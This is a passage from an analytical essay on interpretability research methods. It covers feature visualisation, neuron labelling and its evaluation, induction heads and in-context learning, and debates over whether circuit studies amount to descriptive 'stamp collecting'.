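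Another problem with visualisations is that a network may process them very differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found this in an ordinary InceptionV1. They studied the last layer, where each neuron stands for a known class, such as cats. They fed each neuron's visualisation back into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the two sets of activations were about as different as those for photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis.

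Olah and colleagues had relied on visualisations for both. They argued that a visualisation shows what causes a neuron to activate, because the program added everything in the image to raise the activation. The argument holds for the constructed image, but the neuron may respond to photographs for other reasons. Geirhos and colleagues didn't test the curve neurons. The case for those neurons would hold without visualisations, because the evidence from the drawings, the weights and the hand-built replacement doesn't depend on them.

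### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) defends this kind of work on principle. It argues that interpretability should treat observations without statistics as proper results, and begins by warning that numbers can mislead. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have the same averages, spread and correlation, yet look completely different on a graph. Any single figure leaves out most of the data, and researchers in a young field often don't know whether a metric tracks the property they care about. If it doesn't, repeated measurements and error bars only make the work look rigorous. In an example from Olah and Jermyn's own group, a new way of training sparse autoencoders had promising metrics but looked less promising once someone examined the features.

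Mature sciences can rely on such figures because they have few hypotheses left to separate. For example, physicists can design an experiment for which two theories of gravity predict different results. But a physicist of the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion, and comparing the listed sources would not have revealed the omission. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at a similar stage. They call it pre-paradigmatic, a term associated with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn that describes a field whose researchers haven't yet agreed on what to study or how. Those researchers must first find out which hypotheses to consider, and a single number offers little guidance.

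Olah and Jermyn admit that it is very easy to fool oneself without numbers. As a safeguard, they propose looking for the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. Their example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. The cells would still have been real even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. They say the same of the weights between curve detectors, and think such findings stand "even if they're cherry picked".

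A rough calculation suggests that cherry-picking does not explain the curve weights. Suppose each of the 25 weights in a grid were positive or negative at random. There are about 33.6 million possible patterns, and if 100 of them would pass for a curve, a given grid would have a 1 in 336,000 chance of doing so. Someone who searched 125,000 neuron pairs would then have roughly a 30% chance of finding at least one, so a single curve-shaped grid is weak evidence. But drawings had already established each neuron's orientation, which predicted which grids should contain a curve and which way it should face. The chance that even two grids named in advance would both pass is about 1 in 110 billion. Real weights are not independent of one another, but no plausible correction for this would make chance a likely explanation for a whole family of matching grids.

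A pattern's structure alone doesn't reveal what it is for or how it arose. Schwann observed real cells but was wrong about their origin. Curve neurons respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, an effect that *Curve Detectors* calls combing. It appears in many vision networks, so it is unlikely to be noise. The paper offers several explanations, including the spokes of wheels, a use in detecting fur, and a side effect of how the network builds its line detectors, but doesn't favour any of them. The last would make combing a spandrel in Gould and Lewontin's sense. A researcher who stopped at the first explanation would have a just-so story, even though the pattern is real.

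Structure also does not show that an example is typical. Hooke's drawing proves only that one specimen had cells. Similarly, Olah and Jermyn defend the claim that curve detectors exist, but their argument does not support the claim in *Zoom In* about the typical neuron.

Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that researchers can appeal to structure only after ruling out every other source for it. Saliency maps can look highly structured, but much of that structure comes from the photograph rather than the network, which is why many of them barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. The caveat also applies to one of Olah and Jermyn's own examples of unmistakable structure, though they don't apply it there: the pictures from DeepDream, a 2015 program that exaggerates whatever a network detects. Images constructed purely to maximise an activation tend to look noisy, and,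 as Borowski and colleagues point out, developers add constraints that make them look more natural. Some of the structure in a clear visualisation may therefore come from those constraints. The curve weights are safer evidence, since the network learned them and nobody adjusted them to look like curves.

### The cost of doing without benchmarks

Olah and Jermyn accept measurement, but they want metrics to develop from qualitative work and want researchers to distrust new metrics at first. Supporters of interpretability can still doubt that this is the best approach. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) thinks it unwise to dismiss the field and likes how creative and chaotic it is, but also asks for firmer theory and for studies of problems that people outside the field care about.

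Researchers can call their field pre-paradigmatic for decades. Noam Chomsky published *The Minimalist Program* in 1995 and has consistently presented Minimalism, an approach to the grammar of human languages, as a programme and not a theory. Linguists have worked on it intensively for more than thirty years, and it is still a programme. In their argument, Olah and Jermyn don't say when interpretability should leave the pre-paradigmatic stage, or what would show that it had stayed there too long.

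Benchmarks also affect whose ideas get attention. If an unknown group's strange idea does well on a shared test, other researchers have a reason to look at it. Without such a test, attention goes to already popular groups and ideas, and everyone else has to justify every assumption. Anthropic, which publishes Olah and Jermyn's work, can count on readers for almost anything it releases. Olah and Jermyn have a point that fixed metrics can keep researchers polishing old methods when they should be trying new ones. But benchmarks needn't be permanent or expensive. A small academic team built AxBench, which compares ways of steering a language model's behaviour, in a few months with very little money, and a company of Anthropic's size could replace its benchmarks as often as its ideas changed.

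## Written labels for neurons in language models

Cammarata and colleagues could spend months on ten curve neurons, but the language model GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, too many to study each one that closely. Researchers usually label such a neuron by reading the passages of text that activate it most and writing a phrase for what they have in common. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists some of these labels for GPT-2 XL, including one for words about moving on foot ("ran", "danced", "tiptoed") and one for "together" when it follows "get".

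As with photographs, the top examples are a small fraction of what the neuron responds to. In the largest project of this kind, the labeller saw five excerpts out of 60,000. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that a vision neuron affects the network's output fairly evenly across all inputs, so a label based on the highest activations leaves out most of what the neuron does. Labels can also be too vague. A phrase such as "words related to change" would fit almost any five passages, but whoever wrote it would feel they had found something.

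### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues encountered this problem while trying to label neurons, and described it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT's final layer summarises a sentence in 768 numbers, and the team treated each number as a neuron. They looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in three collections of text. The top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song meant, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from online novels described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

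The team then checked how common this was, using four collections with 624,712 sentences in all: the Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and the novels. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. A set contained the ten sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, the ten that most activated a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

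Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of sentences from neurons, 27 of the 33 from random directions and 4 of the 29 random sets. The patterns in the top sentences were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the text, with each neuron having an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions is at least as serious a problem for labeling neurons, because if a random direction yields a pattern as often as a neuron does, finding a pattern is no evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent anything.

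Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each collection covers such a narrow slice of English that a simple classifier could tell from BERT's numbers which collection a sentence came from. Second, BERT gives similar numbers to similar sentences, so the top ten in any direction tend to be near neighbours and share a topic. That doesn't mean the direction represents the topic, and the top ten from another collection may share a different one. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. The annotator who found the most patterns averaged 1.6 per set, while two others averaged fewer than 0.6.

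BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning. The team sorted sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted common words in each. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. In any single collection the figure was between 23% and 30%, so most trends found in one collection don't hold in all four.

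A label that depends on the text can lead to the wrong conclusion about a model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a hypothetical translation model whose training text mentions no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" could then be a "doctor" neuron or a "male" neuron. Only the "doctor" label would mean that the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias. No sentence from the training text can show which label is right.

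### GPT-4 as labeller and marker

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated the whole procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then scored the labels. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the labelling step. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL, took the five with the highest activation for a given neuron, and gave them to GPT-4 with the activation of every token. GPT-4 replied with a short phrase.

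To score the phrase, the team gave it to GPT-4 again, with fresh excerpts but without the activations. GPT-4 simulated the neuron by using the phrase to predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Half of the ten excerpts were top-activating and half were random. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that most neurons activate so rarely that random excerpts alone would give the simulator little to predict.

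It is better to test whether a label predicts a neuron's activations on text that wasn't used to write the label than to only name the neuron. OpenAI also released the labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons, so the charge of cherry-picking doesn't apply.

The scores are mostly low. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 of the neurons and found an average score of 0.16. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10, and note that a score of 0.718 would be higher than those of roughly 98.5% of neurons. Scores also fall in later layers. In its summary, OpenAI reports over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, but says that most of these "are not very interesting" and acknowledges that the vast majority of the labels score poorly.

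Readers may not notice how poor a label is. Lee and colleagues had five members of their own team rate labels from 1 to 5 while looking at the neurons' activations, without knowing which method had produced each label. They used neurons with original scores above 0.35. GPT-4's labels averaged about 4.4. When the group used simulation to score new GPT-4 labels for neurons of the same kind, the average was only 0.23. They had to use a weaker model as the simulator, which probably explains some of the gap, but the labels clearly look better to a person than their ability to predict activations warrants.

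Bills and colleagues also tried a causal score. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and compared the resulting change in GPT-2's predictions with the change caused by substituting the neuron's average activation. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation. OpenAI acknowledges that a label therefore describes only which text correlates with the neuron's activity. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or counting sentences.

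### Precision, recall and silence

One member of the OpenAI team, Leo Gao, discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that GPT-4's labels were too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, uses a similar case to explain how labels go wrong. Suppose a neuron activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and the label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Two measures separate these faults:

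precision = inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron / all inputs that fit the label

recall = inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron / all inputs that activate the neuron

In an invented example, a collection of text contains "stop" 200 times: 30 after "don't", 20 after "won't" and 150 elsewhere, as in "bus stop". The neuron activates 50 times.

| Label | Inputs that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall |
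|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 200 | 50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The broad label produces 150 false alarms, and the narrow one misses 20 activations. But a researcher who checks the broad label against the top ten examples will find "stop" in all ten and conclude that the label is perfect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proves that asking people whether a label fits the most activating inputs, perhaps the most common test, measures only recall. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) adds that this test doesn't measure recall for the neuron's weaker activations.

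EleutherAI points out that simulation often fails to catch false alarms, even though the simulator also has to predict where the neuron stays inactive. For a neuron whose top excerpts all contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", five random excerpts probably don't contain "stop" at all, so a simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" will still score well.

A neuron's label is falsifiable if it specifies which text should not activate the neuron. For example, a researcher could test the label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't', and nothing else" by writing twenty sentences about bus stops. Strong activations on them would refute it. No sentence can refute the label "words related to ending things", because nobody knows which words it rules out.

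### The best labels under test

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this standard to OpenAI's highest-scoring labels. They counted about 1,700 labels with scores of 0.8 or more, about 0.6% of the total, and picked 300 of these at random. For each label, they used GPT-3.5 to generate 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron activated. To find activations the label missed, they searched a large body of text for passages where the neuron activated and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether the label covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand and judged over 95% valid.

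Even among the top labels, average precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. The neurons failed to activate on about a third of the inputs that fit their labels, and half of their activations were on inputs that did not fit. The neuron labeled "days of the week" did not activate on a mention of Thursday but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels do contain information, since their combined precision and recall score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels assigned to neurons at random.

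Huang and colleagues used a strict test that counted any activation above zero. GPT-4 had written the labels from the strongest activations, and OpenAI claimed only that high-scoring labels account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Some of the misses may therefore be faint activations that matter little, but this doesn't explain the false alarms, where the neuron did not activate at all.

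A label can have a simulation score above 0.8 and still be inaccurate. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5, but the mistake lowers the simulation score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of this is about 0.5%, and otherwise the wrong label can get a perfect score. Across the 300 labels, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the combined measure of precision and recall. However, all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow would hide most relationships.

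Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's output. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, setting them to their values on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team used similar tasks for labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, such as putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital. Neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons did, except for numbers, where they changed it somewhat more often. Neurons chosen because their actual activations tracked the concept changed it far more often. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect. GPT-2 XL therefore had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but GPT-4's labels were a poor guide to them.

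This result counts more against using the labels to edit a model than against using them to describe the input a neuron responds to. Testing two tasks per concept can't rule out that a neuron matters for some other task, but Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, whatever its label.

Huang and colleagues also doubt that ordinary English is precise enough for labels, and would prefer a formal notation such as a programming language. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the words "related to". Another common form, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves open whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) offers a structured language for labels and tests them in two ways. A model writes new examples from the label, which penalises labels that are too broad, and uses the label to sort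 existing examples, which penalises labels that are too narrow.

### High scores without a label

Much of the newer work labels the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, and scores the labels with tests that take less compute. In one test, called fuzzing, a judge model takes a label and a passage with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen asked how well a rule could do at fuzzing without reading the label or the passage.

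In stored results on Neuronpedia, a public website for language-model features, the software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. Chen's rule, which counts the marks and relies on knowing how many the inactive passages carry, reached an accuracy of 0.969 on 500 random features of a small GPT-2 model, where guessing would give 0.5. Language models that judged the passages after reading the labels reached 0.838.

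OpenAI's neuron scores have a related weakness. For the sample of 400 neurons, Chen built a predictor that uses each excerpt's true average activation but no information about individual tokens. Its average score was 0.288, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's simulator. Even predicting activity throughout the five top excerpts and none in the rest scored 0.227. GPT-4 didn't have the information these predictors used, and a label that correctly identifies the topic of the top excerpts deserves some credit. But a score of 0.16 doesn't show that a label picks out the right words.

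Chen preregistered the method and the criterion for each result in many of the analyses, and marks most of the others as chosen after seeing data. The fuzzing comparison on 500 features was preregistered. Chen afterwards found a version of the counting rule that isn't given the number of marks on inactive passages, and its accuracy was 0.905 in an analysis that wasn't preregistered. Chen then froze that rule and preregistered a test on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the judges. The result was inconclusive on 27 runs from another model, Gemma. Neither of the two comparisons with GPT-4's simulator was preregistered. Chen intends to release the preregistrations when the paper is published, so readers can't check them yet.

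This does not show that the judges were counting marks. In another preregistered test, Chen rebuilt the passages so that the marks gave no information about the correct answer, and the accuracy of one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that the flaw changes how the features rank, though the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect such a change.

The best evidence that labels carry information comes from shuffling them. Chen gave OpenAI's labels for the 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.197 with the real activations. When Chen gave each neuron another neuron's label, the average correlation fell to 0.017. Chen wants researchers to publish every score next to the best score a rule can get on the same passages without using the label.

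## Induction heads and the stamp-collecting charge

OpenAI's 307,200 neuron labels all describe one model and help little in understanding another. Researchers who want a case study that led to something more general usually point to the induction head, an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. It is the best single answer to the charge of stamp collecting because it appears in transformers of many sizes, and theorists have worked out how training produces it in simplified networks.

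### How the heads copy a pattern

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, use the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. To predict "Sally", a transformer can use two attention heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the token after it. The list of numbers for "Sally" now includes the information that "Aunt" came just before.
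2. The induction head, in a later layer, works at the second "Aunt". It searches the earlier text for a token that came just after "Aunt", and finds "Sally".
3. It copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises the model's score for "Sally" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training. Researchers therefore test for induction heads by giving a model a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. Only the first copy can help the model predict the second. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as an attention head that, on such input, attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and makes the model more likely to output that token.

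This definition describes behaviour and leaves the mechanism open. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. Olah, one of the paper's authors, thinks most heads that meet the definition are at least primarily induction heads, but allows that some may also have other functions.

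### The case that induction heads drive in-context learning

The team, at Anthropic, had found induction heads in an earlier paper by working through the weights of tiny transformers with two attention layers and no neurons. In 2022 they proposed something much bigger, that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it as follows:

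in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a token, in units called nats. A difference of 0.4 nats means the probability the model gives the right token is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short window early in training and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. In one-layer models, which can't build the two-step mechanism, neither happened. The change was large enough to show as a bump in the model's overall loss curve. Olsson and colleagues also looked at individual words in the opening of the first Harry Potter book. After the change, a model was better at finishing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". An induction head should cause this mistake,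 because "Mrs" had always come before "Dursley" until then.

Two things that happen together may share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest one themselves: perhaps this is when models learn to combine layers at all, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. So they ran an experiment. An attention head decides where to look by comparing the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and a key normally describes the token at its own position. They let each key blend with the one before it:

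new key = s × this token's key + (1 − s) × previous token's key

Training chooses a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. The blended key already contains information about the previous token, so a single layer is enough for an induction head. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now show the sudden improvement and deeper models might show it sooner. This prediction could have failed, but both effects appeared. However, a change that makes induction heads easy to build shows that they are sufficient for the improvement, and larger models may also improve in other ways.

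The ablations are stronger evidence. The team removed heads one at a time in their small models and found that nearly all in-context learning in the attention-only models came from induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, so they relied on three other arguments: that some induction heads also do more abstract tasks, that the mechanism could plausibly extend to such tasks, and that the measurements look alike from the smallest models to the largest.

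The evidence that induction heads perform the abstract tasks is anecdotal, as the paper acknowledges. One head attended to the matching word in a translation. Another was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line contains a month or a colour, and whether it contains an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with about 25% if it had attended equally to all lines. The largest model has 40 layers of 40 heads, and the paper presents three of these 1,600 heads, too few to estimate how much of the model's in-context learning such heads account for.

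Unusually, Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence. This is their overall assessment, taking the strongest argument for each claim:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

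"Medium" seems generous for the last cell. The team had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, compared with 200 for the small ones, so two events that happened at different times could seem simultaneous. But the table shows readers which claim needs more work, which few case studies do.

### A rival kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the weak part of the claim on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which other researchers had since described. The output of a function vector head seems to encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, if a prompt gives "hot: cold" and "big: small" and then asks for the partner of "up", the task is "give the opposite". To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts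 for one task, insert that average into a run where the examples have shuffled answers, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But in most models, a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Anyone who removes many induction heads will therefore also remove some function vector heads, and may attribute the damage to the wrong kind.

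To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while leaving the top function vector heads in place, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap was wider in larger models. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

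The two papers measured different things, so this result does not clearly refute the earlier one. Olsson and colleagues used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which they said they had chosen over few-shot accuracy (accuracy on tasks with examples). When Yin and Steinhardt used the loss difference, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as the models grew. Below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. That fits poorly with the strong ablation results from 2022 in small models, perhaps because the networks and the ways of removing heads differed.

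Induction heads exist and work as described, and they help models to predict text late in a long passage. They are not the main reason why larger models can pick up a task from a few examples, which is what most people mean by in-context learning. But they may still help models to develop that ability during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads and that none changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model to learn the more complex one. This fits with the view of Olsson and colleagues, who considered their argument more solid for the moment when in-context learning appears than for the end of training.

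The correction was possible because both kinds of head have a score that anyone can calculate for any transformer. This let Yin and Steinhardt compare the two case studies and test which kind of head mattered more. Researchers can't do that with two circuits described in words, each in a different model.

### The charge as critics make it now

Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, call most mechanistic interpretability "fundamentally descriptive". In their view, it describes which computations a model performs, but not why the model developed them or how to produce them on purpose. They add that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they usually don't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it too, or whether retraining GPT-2 Small from a different random initialization would produce it again.

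When researchers do check, the answer can depend on how they describe the circuit. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, who followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes. The general method stayed consistent, but the components that carried it out changed considerably. A claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" may therefore be accurate but describe an accident of one training run.

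Biderman and colleagues want theories that make predictions. Their example is Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 cm long and inferred that a moth with an equally long tongue must live there. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. The experiment with blended keys tested a modest prediction of this kind, and Biderman and colleagues count induction heads as a success for the study of training. Induction heads are a success because researchers kept testing the claim that they are linked to in-context learning, and part of it failed. Biderman and colleagues say that later work has "deepened and complicated" this link, and that we can be confident in a link once researchers have confirmed it throughout training and in different settings. But one of the papers they cite for this, by Yin and Steinhardt, found that the link largely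 disappears for few-shot tasks in larger models.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a harsher version of the charge in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a decade of work and millions of dollars have produced exciting findings, of which "none have stood the test of time". Their examples are feature visualisation, saliency maps, the changing meanings of BERT's neurons, sparse autoencoders, and a 2023 circuit study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. That study took months, and the components it identified performed less well when the task's format changed slightly.

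The list is mostly fair, but it leaves out induction heads. The BERT example is also odd in a list of failures, since Bolukbasi and colleagues set out to show how a method misleads, and their warning has held up well. Potts responds to this kind of complaint by arguing that interpretability has already led to many improvements in AI systems, and that critics who place those improvements outside the field define it too narrowly. This answers the complaint about usefulness better than the complaint about stamp collecting, because a finding can improve a product without adding to a theory.

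Hendrycks and Hiscott also have an argument that doesn't depend on the track record. A modern model takes up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone can reduce its behaviour to a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They compare researchers who start from neurons to meteorologists who would trace every molecule in the air. They prefer to study patterns of activity across whole networks, an approach Hendrycks has helped to develop. This is a good objection to trying to explain a whole model one circuit at a time, but a weaker one to studying induction heads, because a rule that holds in many models can be worth knowing even if it covers only a small part of each.

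### An exchange about data points

The 2023 forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that researchers studied induction heads because they were easy to study, and that ordinary measurements of loss and copying had already revealed the sudden gain in ability. On this view, interpretability research nearly always examines phenomena that someone else has already discovered.

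That is partly right, since a bump in a model's loss curve is visible without looking inside the model. But researchers had found induction heads in the weights of small models before they connected the heads with the bump, and without that earlier work they would have had no reason to blend the keys of a one-layer model.

In the discussion that followed, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, defended interpretability as the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning. A commenter, interstice, answered that it amounted to collecting interesting data points. Interstice meant no insult and called such collecting essential, but thought it would go better if researchers had a provisional theory they could use to distinguish expected findings from anomalies. Ngo replied that the description would be fair if the field produced only circuits for recognising particular things. Ngo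 thought the most promising work addressed more fundamental matters, and gave induction heads as one of two examples.

Ngo and interstice both wanted a theory, and interstice asked whether to collect first or theorise first. Interstice proposed the neural tangent kernel as a provisional theory. For each pair of inputs, the kernel measures how much a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other. In extremely wide networks the kernel hardly changes during training, so mathematicians can solve for the result of training. Ngo doubted that the kernel would help much, because a grand theory of deep learning would have to connect our understanding of neural networks to our understanding of the real world.

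A later result gives interstice some support. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculated the kernel from trained networks and looked for its strongest patterns. In two toy networks that interpretability researchers often use, these patterns lined up with the known features, including the wave-like ones in a network that does modular addition. Lin could judge the method only because the correct features were known in advance, and a collection of well-understood cases can supply theorists with such answers. Both networks are tiny, so the result doesn't yet show that the kernel would help anyone interpret a language model.

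### Theory built on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues hoped the sudden change in training would serve as a "Rosetta stone" between interpretability and the mathematical study of learning. Theorists began working on the problem within about a year.

Bietti and colleagues, in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), invented a language in which most tokens follow fixed statistics, but the token after certain trigger words differs from text to text. Only a model that looks back at the same text can predict it. A small transformer learned the fixed statistics quickly and the induction head more slowly. To explain how weights could store the mechanism, the team treated each weight matrix as a memory of pairs:

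W = v₁u₁ᵀ + v₂u₂ᵀ + … , so that W uᵢ ≈ vᵢ

Each u is the list of numbers for an input, and each v is the list for its matching output. In a space with many dimensions, random lists barely overlap, so presenting u₁ retrieves v₁ with little interference from the other pairs. Bietti and colleagues showed, in a simplified model, that a few steps of ordinary training are enough to store the correct pairs in each matrix.

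In a 2023 paper on a small classification task, Gautam Reddy investigated why the heads appear so abruptly. Reddy reduced the induction head to a two-parameter model that behaved much like the full network, and traced the sudden jump to the way the steps depend on one another. Copying helps little until the head attends to the right place, which it can't do until each token carries information about its neighbour. Progress on one step makes the next more useful to learn, so improvement is slow for a long time and then very fast.

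Nichani, Damian and Lee went furthest beyond the original finding. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024), they studied texts in which each token depends on some earlier token, not necessarily the one just before it. They proved that training a simplified two-layer transformer on such texts leads the first layer to record which token depends on which. The proof relies on a token sharing more information with the one it directly depends on than with more distant ones, and on the training signal reflecting this difference. When every token depends on its immediate predecessor, the result is an induction head. Other patterns of dependence should produce other circuits, so the theorem also applies to cases that nobody had documented.

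A description of one kind of head led to an explanation of how it forms, and the explanation covers more than the original case. Critics of stamp collecting say this step from description to general explanation is missing. But all three results concern simplified networks and artificial data. They explain how a model comes to copy patterns, not the few-shot learning in large models that made induction heads famous.

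Simon and colleagues, who proposed a "learning mechanics", see a role for such simplified cases. Physicists learned a great deal from the hydrogen atom because they could solve its equations exactly, and deep learning theorists look for similarly solvable settings. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will give interpretability firmer foundations. But they mainly want to predict broad averages, such as a model's overall performance, and they expect their theory to fail in many small or specially built networks. The overview of their evidence lists scaling laws, very wide networks and representations that different models share, but no circuits. Induction heads show that case studies can contribute to theory, but the theory Simon and colleagues see emerging has so far drawn mostly on other sources.

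### Whether one fertile case is enough

Biologists have long had to defend descriptive work. In *Why Descriptive Science Still Matters* (2007), the entomologists Grimaldi and Engel complained that people rarely use the word "descriptive" without "merely" in front of it, and pointed out that a theory is only as good as the descriptions that support it. Casadevall and Fang, writing as journal editors in *Descriptive Science* (2008), agreed that observation is vital, especially when a new instrument has just opened up a field, and that it leads to hypotheses nobody would otherwise have thought of. They also conceded that descriptive research is seldom conclusive by itself.

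Most critics of interpretability could accept all of this. Grimaldi and Engel also argue that scientists never describe a specimen in isolation, which helps the critics. An entomologist who names a new beetle has to compare it with known ones and say how it differs. Many circuit studies skip that comparison. If Biderman and colleagues are right that most circuit studies cover one model, often at one checkpoint, those studies fall short of what an entomologist would call a description.

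The success of induction heads is also weak evidence about the average case study, because people cite them for having succeeded. Hendrycks and Hiscott selected their examples too, but chose disappointments. A field that had published 100 circuits, three of which had led to any theory, could supply both a defender's favourite example and a critic's list of five disappointments. To find out which is more typical, someone would have to take every circuit published in, say, 2022 and 2023 and trace what later researchers did with it. The critics and defenders discussed here offer examples instead of such a count.

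Several properties may have made induction heads so productive for research. They can be identified with a test that works on any transformer. Their mechanism is simple enough to write down as equations, and it appears at a point in training that is easy to see on a graph. It also occurs in many models, so a theory that explains it applies to more than one network. Studying the first example carefully did not guarantee any of this. Researchers studied curve detectors at least as carefully, and Olah and colleagues still described their evidence from other networks as anecdotal.

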